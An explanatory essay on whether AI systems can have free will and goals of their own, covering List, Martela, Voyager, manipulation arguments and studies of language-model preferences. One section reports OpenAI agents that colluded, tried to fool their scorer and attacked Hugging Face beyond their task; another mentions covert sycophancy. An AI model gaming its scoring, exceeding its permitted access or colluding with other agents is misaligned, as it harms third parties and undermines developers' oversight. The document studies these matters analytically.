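Most philosophers don't think determinism rules out free will. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. Many compatibilists count an action as free if it came from the agent's own reasons and values, without coercion, even if the agent couldn't have done anything else.

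*Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) applies a version of this to language models. Porter set the temperature to zero, so that randomness couldn't affect the answers, and gave the models moral dilemmas with complications such as personal relationships and social pressure. Porter reports that the models adjusted their choices in response to new information and to inconsistencies, and concludes that they show features of free will. This is some evidence that their output is sensitive to reasons. But Porter's criteria also include psychological discomfort at one's own inconsistency, and a written answer can't show that a model feels such discomfort.

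Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, still requires alternatives for free will, partly because an account that drops this requirement could be accused of watering free will down. One of his examples is Martin Luther, who supposedly said he could do no other when told to renounce his criticism of the Church. Some philosophers conclude that Luther acted freely without having an alternative. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

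On List's account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: the system pursues goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. A belief is a representation of how things are, and a desire is a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states.
- *Alternative possibilities*: there are different courses of action that the system could take.
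- *Causal control*: the system's beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to its actions.

List explains control with the example of raising one's arm to vote. The intention to vote "yes" makes the difference if the arm would have stayed down without it and would also have gone up with it in other, similar circumstances. The exact state of every neuron in the voter's brain usually fails this test. If one neuron had fired a millisecond later, the brain would have been in a different state, but the arm would still have gone up. So the intention better explains why the arm went up, even though neurons carry out the intention.

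List tests whether something meets the conditions by asking whether we need to assume that it does to explain its behaviour. The idea comes from Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by working out what it would be sensible for it to do, given certain beliefs and desires. If a colleague wants to catch her train and believes that it goes at half past five, we can predict that she will leave the office at five without knowing anything about her neurons. Dennett held that anything we can usefully predict this way, over a wide range of behaviour, is by definition an intentional system.

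List treats success in explaining behaviour as evidence, not a definition. He compares it to a driving licence, which is good evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. This gives him a better answer than Dennett has to Keshet's objection that a useful way of predicting something doesn't show what the thing is. We also believe in gravity because it explains so much, and few people think gravity is just a way of talking.

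List argues for alternatives in the same way. A political scientist who explains why someone voted for one party assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from, considered them in light of her preferences, and picked one on that basis. This kind of explanation makes no sense without the options. List concludes that if we need to explain an AI system's behavior this way, we have good reason to say that the system has alternatives.

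### How one state can leave two futures open

This still doesn't explain how a deterministic computer could have any alternatives. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose a robot in a mine has reached a fork, and its complete physical state, including every switch in its computer, is either s1 or s2. Each state has exactly one successor.

| Physical state now | Agent-level state now | Next physical state | What the robot does |
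|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | A | t1 | takes the left tunnel |
| s2 | A | t2 | takes the right tunnel |

In both s1 and s2, the robot wants diamonds and believes that either tunnel may contain some. We explain what the robot does by that want and that belief, without mentioning individual switches, so s1 and s2 count as one agent-level state, A. s1 can lead only to t1, and s2 only to t2. But a robot in state A may go left or right, so A leaves two futures open. In general, an action is possible for an agent if at least one of the physical states that count as its present agent-level state leads to that action.

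An obvious objection is that if the robot is in s1, it was always going to go left, and "A" merely leaves out the information that determines which way it goes. List would answer that this assumes only the physical level counts. He takes the agent level seriously because our best explanations of people need it, and our best explanations of some machines may need it too.

But open futures alone don't show that something chooses, because almost anything has them if we describe it coarsely enough. The description "a die is in the cup" leaves six results open. A description of a chatbot that mentions only the user's question and a temperature of zero can leave several answers open, because other customers' traffic can change the rounding in its calculations. Nobody would conclude from this that the chatbot chose its answer.

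The account therefore depends mostly on control, which is in some tension with open futures. If a robot in state A sometimes goes left and sometimes right, its wants and beliefs don't explain why it went left this time. Suppose that a hundred equally likely physical states count as A, and that 95 of them lead left. The robot in the mine will then go right as often as the hospital robot with its coin, and we can ask again what part the robot played in the outcome. List could reply that the robot first forms an intention to go right, and that this intention makes the difference to its movements. That would give the robot control over where it goes, but it wouldn't explain why the robot formed that intention. Human decisions raise the same puzzle, so it gives us no special reason to deny that machines can choose.

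A system can also be open at the agent level and still be easy to predict. List's friends know that he dislikes alcohol and orders a soft drink in every restaurant, but he sees no reason to deny that he chooses the drink.

List does not say that any present AI system has free will. He aims to set out the criteria for it, though he does think we have good reasons to view many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. He cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models had learned internal representations of places and dates that stayed stable when the wording of the prompt changed. He suggests that whether models have beliefs is largely a question for experiment.

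He concedes that present systems are often very reactive. A self-driving car does nothing until someone gives it a destination, and many chatbots produce output only when prompted. He compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant. He also imagines a drone that guards a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody listed in advance. On his account, free will comes in degrees and doesn't require consciousness. Moral responsibility requires both free will and a capacity for moral thought.

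### Martela and Voyager

Frank Martela goes further than List, arguing in a 2025 paper that the only viable way to explain Voyager and the drone Spitenik is to credit them with functional free will (abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*). He contrasts this with physical free will, in which an agent's intentions would alter chains of physical causes, and he doesn't claim that Voyager or Spitenik has physical free will or is conscious. List rejects the contrast because it may suggest that functional free will is a lesser kind, and in his view free will exists only at the level of agents.

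Because Spitenik is fictional, Voyager is the better test. It dates from May 2023 and runs on an early version of GPT-4, so it is old by the standards of late 2026. Wang, Xie and colleagues (*Voyager*, 2023) built a scaffold that calls the model in several roles to play *Minecraft*, a game in which players explore a landscape, gather materials and make tools. They did not train the model to play it. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which presents a later system based on Voyager, describes these roles as three agents.

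The *curriculum agent* proposes the next task. The scaffold gives it a list of what Voyager is carrying, nearby blocks and creatures, Voyager's health and hunger, and the tasks Voyager has completed or failed. In a desert, a sensible proposal would be to collect sand and cactus before looking for iron. The *action agent* then writes a short program to carry out the task, and the scaffold runs it in the game and returns any error messages. One program tried to make an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in *Minecraft*, and after the error message the model wrote a program for a wooden axe instead. The *critic agent* checks whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to change. Once a program works, the scaffold stores it in a library of skills and retrieves the five most relevant skills for each new task.

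Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different kinds of item, 3.3 times as many as the other agents that Wang and colleagues tested. It made a diamond tool in one of three runs, and none of the other agents made one.

Martela understandably thinks that Voyager meets the conditions. It represents its surroundings and a target, it could pursue many different tasks, and what it does depends on the task it settles on. If the curriculum agent had proposed a furnace instead of a pickaxe, the action agent would have written a different program.

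But it is much less clear that assuming free will is the only viable way to explain Voyager's behaviour. The scaffold moves Voyager to a new task after four failed rounds, though someone watching might say that it had lost patience. Some of the variety in its tasks comes from the temperature setting, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.1 in the curriculum agent to encourage diversity and to zero everywhere else. Voyager is a good example of why, as *Interrogating artificial agency* argues, we must look at a system's architecture as well as its behaviour to judge whether it is an agent.

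Examining the scaffold doesn't refute Martela's argument, though. It explains when Voyager prompts GPT-4 for a new task, but not why GPT-4 proposed cactus rather than iron. We would probably explain that by saying that Voyager was in a desert, aimed to make discoveries, and could reach cactus. This looks like an explanation by goals and options. Watching the game can't show whether GPT-4's mechanism compared those options or produced a plausible suggestion without comparing anything.

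### Thermostats and chess computers

List argues that if free will is whatever we need to assume to explain behaviour, a thermostat has none. We can say that it believes the room is cold and wants it to be 20°C, but we don't need to, because a simpler mechanical explanation is available. For example, if someone holds a candle near a thermostat in a freezing room, the heating goes off because the sensor is warm. Saying that the thermostat believes the room is warm adds nothing to that explanation.

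List thinks the same goes for a chess computer. We can describe it without mentioning goals, as a system whose states are the possible positions on the board, with a rule that maps each position to the next. This works less well than it does for the thermostat, because there are far too many positions to write the rule out case by case. The practical way to state the rule is that the program makes the move with the best score, which mentions a goal again. List notes this difficulty in a footnote. Since he already holds that free will comes in degrees, the simplest solution would be to credit the chess computer with a very small amount. That agrees with the modest sense in which it chooses, but it also makes having free will less impressive.

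A harder problem is that what we need to assume about a machine may depend on how much we know. List says that if an AI system is so complex that explaining it without goals is practically infeasible, then crediting it with choice seems warranted, as it is with people. But better tools could make such an explanation feasible, and it would be strange if that took away the machine's free will.

List's own test of control suggests a solution. We can ask whether changing a system's goal would change its actions in many circumstances, while changing small physical details would usually make no difference. The answer doesn't depend on who asks. Learning more about a mechanism also doesn't always let us explain it without goals and beliefs. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at "rabbit", their explanation referred to a word that the model represented in advance. So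 the better reason to deny that a thermostat has free will is that it has so few ways of reaching its goal. If the radiator breaks, the thermostat keeps signaling for heat, whereas Voyager rewrites its program when an attempt fails.

### Goals that someone else installed

The thermostat objection is that List's conditions are too easy to meet. Derk Pereboom, a philosopher who doubts that anyone has the free will needed for moral responsibility, argues that a system could meet conditions like these and still not be free, because someone else gave it its goals. He describes four versions of a man called Plum, who commits a murder for his own advantage. In the first, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community trained him to do so as a child. In the fourth,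 he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. In every version he acts on his own desires and responds to reasons. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to matter. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either.

The philosopher Alfred Mele has a related example. In a deterministic world, a goddess assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom because she has worked out that the man who grows from it will do a certain thing thirty years later. He grows up normally and does it for his own reasons. If he isn't free, it is hard to say why someone in the same world with an ordinary origin would be.

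Voyager resembles these cases quite closely. Wang and colleagues wrote a goal into the curriculum agent's prompt, in the first person: "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible". If a manipulator's influence takes away freedom, Voyager has little freedom.

One reply is to accept that manipulated agents can be free. List points out that judges don't require people to have controlled the whole process that formed their character, because by that standard nobody would be responsible for anything. On this view, it doesn't matter where a goal came from so long as the agent now acts on it in the right way. This is consistent, but hard to accept for the first version of Plum, whose every thought is caused by neuroscientists.

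The alternative is to find a difference between the cases. In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff argues that when someone directly manipulates a person, the resulting behaviour isn't an exercise of that person's intentional agency, because its causes run through somebody else's agency. If he is right, Plum under moment-to-moment control fails List's first condition, so List's account doesn't imply that he is free. A language model can be in much the same position. When Anthropic's researchers forced "green" into the middle of a poem, the model wrote a line that led up to that word, but it would be misleading to say that the model had settled on it. Buckareff's argument is weaker when a designer sets a goal once and then leaves it alone.

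The conclusion of Pereboom's manipulation argument is about moral responsibility, and one can choose without being responsible. If a hypnotist makes a man prefer chocolate ice cream, and the man then looks at the menu and orders chocolate, it seems natural to say that he chose it and that the preference wasn't really his. So the argument shows at most that agents with installed goals lack autonomy, not that they never choose.

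In an interview with ZME Science, Martela says the developer of an AI drone still has the main responsibility for what it does. He compares an AI system to a dog that attacks a child. People blame the dog and try to train it, but the owner has to teach it to behave or keep it out of situations where it can do harm.

### Are designers different from parents?

People got their first goals from evolution and their upbringing, so getting goals from designers deprives a machine of autonomy only if designers differ from evolution and upbringing in some way that matters. Turing thought the two cases were closely comparable. In his plan for educating a child machine, the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He also wondered whether anyone can be certain that his own original work was not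 "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

He himself noted that evolution has to wait for random mutations, while an experimenter who has traced the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will correct it. Designers know what they are aiming at, but it isn't obvious why this should affect whether the machine chooses. Suppose lightning struck a swamp and happened to produce exactly the egg that Mele's goddess would have made. The man who grew from it would have the same thoughts as the goddess's man and do the same things for the same reasons. If one of them chooses, it is hard to deny that the other does. The goddess's intention gives us someone else to blame, but it doesn't change anything in the man. Parents also often have definite intentions for their children, and we don't usually think this stops the children from choosing.

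Living things may also differ from machines in having needs of their own, which some philosophers and biologists consider essential to having goals at all. That would be a difference in the machine itself, regardless of who made it.

Continuing control seems a better candidate. A company can retrain its model, change its instructions or restore last month's version whenever the model's behavior disappoints it, whereas parents lose most of their power over a child as the child grows up. An agent that can keep its goals only while someone else permits it is less autonomous than one that doesn't need permission, even if neither chose its original goals. But this too is a matter of degree, since governments and employers have some control over people, and a company could give up its control over a model by publishing it for others to run.

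The agent's ability to revise its goals matters at least as much. A woman whose parents raised her to take over the family farm may decide at thirty that she would rather teach. The values she uses to decide also came from somewhere, so she hasn't created herself from nothing, but she has weighed some of what she was given against the rest and changed her aims as a result. This doesn't obviously require more than an algorithm, since a program can revise its own instructions. Voyager, though, has no way to revise its ultimate goal. It can give up on a pickaxe after four attempts, but its scaffold sends the same ultimate goal with every request for a new task.

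## Have larger and further-trained models acquired preferences or goals of their own?

Voyager's ultimate goal came from a sentence in its prompt. But a language model may have leanings that nobody wrote into a prompt, such as a tendency to rank one outcome above another whenever someone asks. If these leanings became more consistent as models grew, scaling might be giving models preferences of their own to guide their choices. Researchers have tested this fairly directly by making models of different sizes choose between pairs of options.

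### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models pairs of these, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". This format is called a *forced choice* because it doesn't allow "no preference" as an answer.

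The researchers asked each question several times, so the result for each pair is a percentage. They also swapped the order of the options, because some models favour one letter. A model that always answered "A" would pick the kayak only when it came first. The kayak would therefore win half the time over both orders, and the model would correctly appear indifferent.

Mazeika and colleagues call a model's preferences coherent if it has a preference between every two options and those preferences never form a circle. A model that preferred a kayak to a horse, the horse to ten dollars and ten dollars to the kayak would have circular preferences. If a model chose by coin toss, its preferences would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three options, because three comparisons can turn out in eight ways and two of those are circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of these sets were circular,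 and the share was much higher in weaker models.

Even the strongest models sometimes contradict themselves, so the researchers describe the answers with a formula that allows for noise. It treats the value, or *utility*, of an outcome as a number that varies from one occasion to the next around an average $\mu$, with a typical spread $\sigma$. On each occasion, the outcome with the higher number wins. If the variation follows a bell curve, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

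$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose the kayak has an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, while ten dollars has an average of 0.2 and a spread of 0.8. The averages differ by 0.8, and the bottom of the fraction is √(0.36 + 0.64), which is 1. The model therefore picks the kayak with probability $\Phi(0.8)$, or 79%. If both spreads were twice as large, the fraction would be 0.4 and the probability would fall to 66%, although the averages would be the same.

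The researchers used each model's answers to estimate an average score and a spread for every outcome, then checked how well these estimates predicted its choices. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, so a single ranking with some noise described their choices better than those of weaker models.

Part of the noise may come from sampling. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) avoids sampling noise by directly using the gap between the scores a model gives to the possible answers.

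### What a consistent ranking does and doesn't show

A program with no preferences could pass the test for circular choices by always picking the description that comes first in the alphabet. It would give an answer for every pair, and it would rank "An asteroid impacts Earth" above "Global poverty rates decline". So coherence alone doesn't show that a system values anything.

But this program would give different answers if someone translated the descriptions into French. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages. They also rephrased the question, added typing errors, replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as red and blue, and placed the question inside long files of code. The rankings stayed much the same, so in these two models they must depend largely on what the descriptions mean.

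Some evidence also suggests that the rankings have a counterpart inside the models. A simple program could estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal state, and it did so more accurately for larger models. This evidence is limited, because a network doesn't always use the information that a program can read from it, as the experiments on rhyme showed.

The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance for a long list, though many answers still didn't match the ranking.

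The study mostly compares models by their scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. A model can score higher because it has more parameters, more training data or better training after pretraining. The trend shows that coherence rises with capability, but not how much of the rise is due to size.

### When a model can answer "depends"

A forced choice also makes it impossible to tell a firm preference from a slight one. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. In one version, the models had to pick a value. In another, they could also answer that they preferred both equally or that it depended on the situation. With those options, the models declined to pick a value in at least 48% of the comparisons, and some declined every time.

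The researchers then had the models decide what to do in 3,000 imaginary dilemmas that set these values against each other, and ranked the values by how often each model chose them. They compared this ranking with the one each model gave in the abstract, using a correlation that is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a value in every abstract comparison, and about 0.7 when it could decline to pick, because only its firmer preferences remained.

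When models could also decline in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Some of this fall is probably an artefact, because a model that declines nearly every dilemma leaves too few decisions to rank 16 values well.

The conclusion about capability also depends on the answer format. When models had to answer every question, the more capable ones matched their stated values no better than the less capable ones. When models could decline to answer in the abstract comparisons only, the more capable ones matched their stated values better. Both results come from just 16 models, so neither is very secure.

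A model that declines to choose may still have values. A sensible person asked whether privacy matters more than truthfulness would probably also say that it depends. But the result limits what we can infer from a coherent ranking. Although GPT-4o can rank 500 outcomes in much the same order however the question is phrased, some of those rankings may exist only because the researchers insisted on an answer.

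The study also found that reminding models of their stated values doesn't reliably make them follow those values. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. A few models then followed the ranking more closely, but many followed it less closely, including all the Claude models.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model faces no consequences for its answer to a hypothetical dilemma, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models do the work they chose. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest available earlier in 2026.

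In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a job and a version with exactly twice as much work. Some jobs were tedious, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius, and others were creative, such as writing 20 or 40 crossword clues. When comparing tedious and creative jobs with the same length of output, most models chose the short version more often for the tedious ones. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models. The trend was clearest among the nine models that always write out their reasoning first, but could be due to chance among the nine that don't reason this way.

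In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. For the rest, the researchers asked models to write whatever they liked, then worked out questions that would lead to similar text. Nearly every model preferred these questions to all the Quora questions. The free writing was mostly quiet reflection on subjects such as memory and attention, and a model that labelled the tone called 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative".

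Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted scores imply that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids having to disappoint the user but doesn't flatter them.

More capable models had circular preferences among questions less often, which is consistent with what Mazeika and colleagues found. But the order of the options had a large effect. Six of the 20 models favored one position so strongly that they would have picked it at least 76% of the time when choosing between two equally attractive questions. The trend was somewhat weaker without those six. For a separate set of professional tasks, such as work in law or real estate, the trend nearly disappeared after a similar exclusion.

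The researchers prefer to keep the biased models in, since a model that picks by position is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring how orderly a model's choices are, but the results without the biased models are more relevant to whether stronger models have acquired more orderly *preferences*, because a small model that picks whatever comes first may not be comparing the tasks.

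It is also unclear what a model has at stake in these choices. Wang and colleagues argue that the choice has real consequences for the model, because it must do the task. A person who picked the longer list would find the work tedious, but we don't know that converting 80 temperatures is any burden to a network. The researchers take no position on whether models experience anything. They use "preference" to mean only a stable disposition to choose one thing over another.

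### Offering a model what it prefers

If a model's ranking of outcomes worked like a set of desires, the model should try harder for an outcome near the top than for one near the bottom. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this on seven models. The researchers first obtained each model's ranking with the forced-choice method. The rankings were highly coherent and correctly predicted about 94% of the comparisons held back for checking.

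The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. A panel of other language models judged which entry was better, without information about the outcomes.

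The researchers made three more comparisons to check that a prompt could affect writing quality at all. The table shows how often the judges preferred the entry written under the first condition, excluding ties.

| Comparison | First entry judged better |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to do well against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
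| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to how well the models wrote. An explicit plea led them to write better, so they had room to improve. Their work got worse when winning would support something harmful, so what the sponsor would fund did affect it.

A defender of the rankings could reply that a model may not believe in the sponsor, and that people also write no better for an imaginary prize. But disbelief makes it hard to explain why an imaginary harmful cause should matter. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so values that developers deliberately train may affect a model's work even though the rankings that emerge from forced choices do not.

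Some preferences do carry over into other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Giving advice and refusing requests are similar to answering the original question, because the model is still judging an outcome. Working harder to bring that outcome about is less similar, and is closer to what we normally mean by having a goal.

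Games give a similar result. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions and used those preferences to predict the last round of several games. The last round has no later moves to plan for, so bad planning can't explain a failed prediction. The predictions were still wrong, most consistently about how much money a model would earn for itself.

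The studies suggest that more capable models answer questions about preferences more consistently and have some stable leanings about what work to do. But there is little evidence that these leanings guide their behaviour in general, the way the goal of winning guides a chess program's moves.

### Why an unintended preference may still not be the model's own

Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences they found "emergent", because training doesn't obviously explain them. Companies want their models to do tedious work, for example, and gain nothing from a model that avoids real estate. The researchers conclude that AI systems have "private" preferences, roughly as individual people do.

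This claim goes further than the evidence. Training can produce a preference that no one intended. People who write about dull work usually complain about it, so a model that learns from their text might learn to avoid dull work. To check this, researchers would have to compare the models with versions that had only been through pretraining. Wang and colleagues had no access to such versions, which they list as a limitation, so they could not test which preferences come from pretraining and which from later training.

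Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preference rankings were more alike, and they suspect the reason is that companies train their models on much the same text. If so, scale makes models better at absorbing the preferences in that text, which is almost the opposite of each model developing preferences of its own.

The outside origin of a preference doesn't settle whether it is the model's own, any more than it does for people. An emergent preference even meets part of the earlier condition for a goal of one's own, because no designer set it and it arises from the model's training. But a car whose steering pulls to the left also has a tendency nobody intended, and we wouldn't say the car has a goal of turning left. We would expect an agent with a goal of its own to do more, such as pursue it in new circumstances, give up other things for it, or resist losing it.

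Mazeika and colleagues looked at whether models resist losing their preferences. They added outcomes in which a model's future preferences would reverse, and found that larger models ranked large reversals lower. The models were only answering questions about imaginary outcomes, so the rankings may not show attachment to their values. The researchers note that they found no sign of models actively resisting such changes.

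The researchers could also change the preferences. They trained a model to give the same answers as a simulated assembly of American citizens, and the new preferences carried over to situations that weren't in the training. A model has little autonomy if its developer can change its preferences.

### What OpenAI's agents were trying to do

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, which looks like much stronger evidence that AI systems have acquired goals of their own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent a small team to OpenAI to find out why the agents did it, and published its report as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

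OpenAI had given the agents tasks from a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a program by using one specified weakness, and the instructions said that any other approach would fail. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test's makers estimate that nobody could break into about 30–40% of the programs by using the specified weakness. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 began communicating with one another, and roughly 700 of those later joined the attack.

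METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to get a passing score. The agents wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they wanted to know how it worked so that they could fool it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mostly to find clues about the scorer, and less to steal solutions. Greenblatt (2026), in his own summary of the *Brief independent investigation*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

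OpenAI hadn't asked for the communication, the cheating or the attack. Its engineers had designed a test with limits, and the agents broke those limits. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. It is therefore misleading to say, as The National did a month before METR published its findings, that the systems behaved exactly as people had designed them to.

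But breaking a limit doesn't require a new goal. A courier who has to deliver a parcel by noon may drive through a red light, which is a forbidden means to the goal he was given. If he throws the parcel away and drives to the beach, he has a new goal. One test is whether the behavior would continue if it stopped serving the original goal. The courier would have no reason to break the law if the lights were green, but a man who wanted to go to the beach would go whether or not it helped deliver the parcel.

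By this test, the attack was mostly a new means. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Activity against Hugging Face also fell once many of the agents had stopped running and the attack had produced little that helped fool the scorer. These two causes are hard to separate, so the fall is only weak evidence. Still, nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents wanted access to Hugging Face for its own sake.

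However, the agents' goal wasn't quite the one in their instructions. OpenAI told them to break into the software in a particular way, and they tried to make a scorer believe that they had. One plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning had rewarded high scores so often that the models came to pursue the score itself. This is a guess, because METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training. If it is right, the goal differed from the instructions but came from the training, which had rewarded something other than what the developer wanted.

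The agents' readiness to help one another is the best candidate for a goal of their own. Some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their work early, to get information that only the others could use. Other agents persuaded one to do this while it still had plenty of time left. It wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own score would seem to have no reason to help once its own chances were gone.

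METR reports two facts that make this less surprising. Many of the agents that took such risks believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. One researcher also noted that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Helping would then be a trained habit applied in the wrong setting, though it could also be a real goal, just as kindness in people is often both.

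The incident gives better evidence of choice in the modest sense than the rhyming couplets do. METR describes one agent that considered a risky experiment, estimated that it had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling the agent's own task, and decided against it. The agent appears to have represented two courses of action, weighed them by a goal and settled on one. The main doubt is whether its written reasoning produced the decision or merely accompanied it, which a transcript alone can't settle. If the reasoning did produce the decision, further training of present designs has already produced machines that choose in this sense, and the training claim can hold only if "choice" requires more.

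Limits in METR's account make it more reliable about what the agents did than about why they did it. The team had over a thousand very long transcripts and six days on site, so it left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR warns that its agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The team also couldn't run experiments on the unreleased research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report.

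### Who decides what AI researches?

Companies also use AI agents to help develop new AI, which might seem to give the agents more say over their own goals. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it said that people still supervise the work.

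The same month, OpenAI said in a statement called *Research acceleration* that its systems had reached the level of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is also self-reported. OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities".

If both companies' accounts are accurate, their systems choose a growing share of the steps in a research project, while people still choose its purpose. Voyager made similar choices on a smaller scale when it decided to collect cactus before iron. A rise from 26% to 100% would mean that Claude led every project, but that alone wouldn't show that it had picked any of the aims. Showing that would take different evidence, such as a system turning down an assigned project because it judged another more worthwhile, when nobody had trained or told it to make such judgements.

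## Does a chooser have to keep itself alive?

If a research project that Claude leads fails, Anthropic loses time and money, but Claude is no worse off in any obvious way. A bacterium that fails to find food dies. Some biologists and philosophers think this is a difference in kind between organisms and present machines. They hold that a system's goals are its own only if it has to keep itself in existence, because only then can things go well or badly for the system itself and not just for its owner.

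### How a bacterium makes itself

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* takes in sugar and other small molecules, and its metabolism turns them into proteins, fats and DNA. Many of the proteins are enzymes, which speed up metabolic reactions. Others sit among the fats in the membrane around the cell and control what passes through it. The membrane keeps the fluid inside in the condition that proteins need to fold into working shapes. So neither the membrane nor working proteins could exist without the other. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for self-production.

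*Organisational closure* is a more exact term for the same circle. An enzyme or a membrane acts as a constraint: it channels a process, as a pipe channels water. A system has organisational closure if each of its constraints depends on others in the system for its existence and helps to produce others. A candle flame lacks closure because, although its heat melts the wax that feeds it, it makes neither the wax nor the wick. A cell has closure but isn't sealed off, since it has to keep taking in food and getting rid of waste.

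*E. coli* finds food by swimming in a straight line, tumbling on the spot and setting off again in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration around it is rising, so overall it drifts towards the sugar. Sugar is good for the bacterium without anyone having to decide so, because it keeps the cell making its own parts, and a poison is bad because it stops that process. But 20°C is the right temperature for a thermostat only because someone set the dial to 20.

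This arguably gives the bacterium a goal of its own, but it doesn't make it a chooser, even in the modest sense. As far as anyone knows, the bacterium doesn't represent two places and compare them, whereas the chess program does compare its moves, though by a goal that someone else supplied. So choosing must take more than keeping oneself alive. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly argues that a system that has to maintain itself can succeed or fail, but that agency in the strong sense also requires it to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in light of what hasn't happened yet.

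The claim worth discussing is therefore that self-maintenance is necessary, and that a system without it can compare alternatives only on someone else's behalf.

### Algorithmic mimicry

Jaeger (2023) argues from biology in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that AI only imitates agency. He calls the chance that a language model will ever achieve anything like an organism's agency "almost infinitesimally small".

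He says an organism's first goal is to go on existing, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm gets its instructions, data and target from people, so it always acts on somebody's behalf. Training without human labels doesn't change this in his view, because people still set the task of finding patterns in the data.

He also thinks scale is irrelevant. A larger model has more computational complexity, which roughly means that it takes more calculation steps to work out what the model will do. It doesn't gain organisational complexity, which means that a system's parts produce one another, as a cell's do. This narrow point seems right, since a network with ten times as many parameters still doesn't make any of the chips it runs on.

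Jaeger's most ambitious argument uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds to separate algorithms from organisms. Chess is a *small world*, because the rules define every position and move in advance. An organism lives in a *large world*, where most problems aren't defined in advance. A woman walking through a forest can smell smoke, hear a bird and feel a stone in her shoe, and she has to decide which of these matters before she can solve a problem.

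He calls this the problem of relevance and argues that no algorithm can solve it in general. To search for what is relevant, an algorithm needs a list of candidates and a standard for judging them. But drawing up the list already requires judging what is relevant, which requires another list, and so on. In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues conclude that agency and cognition are "fundamentally not computational".

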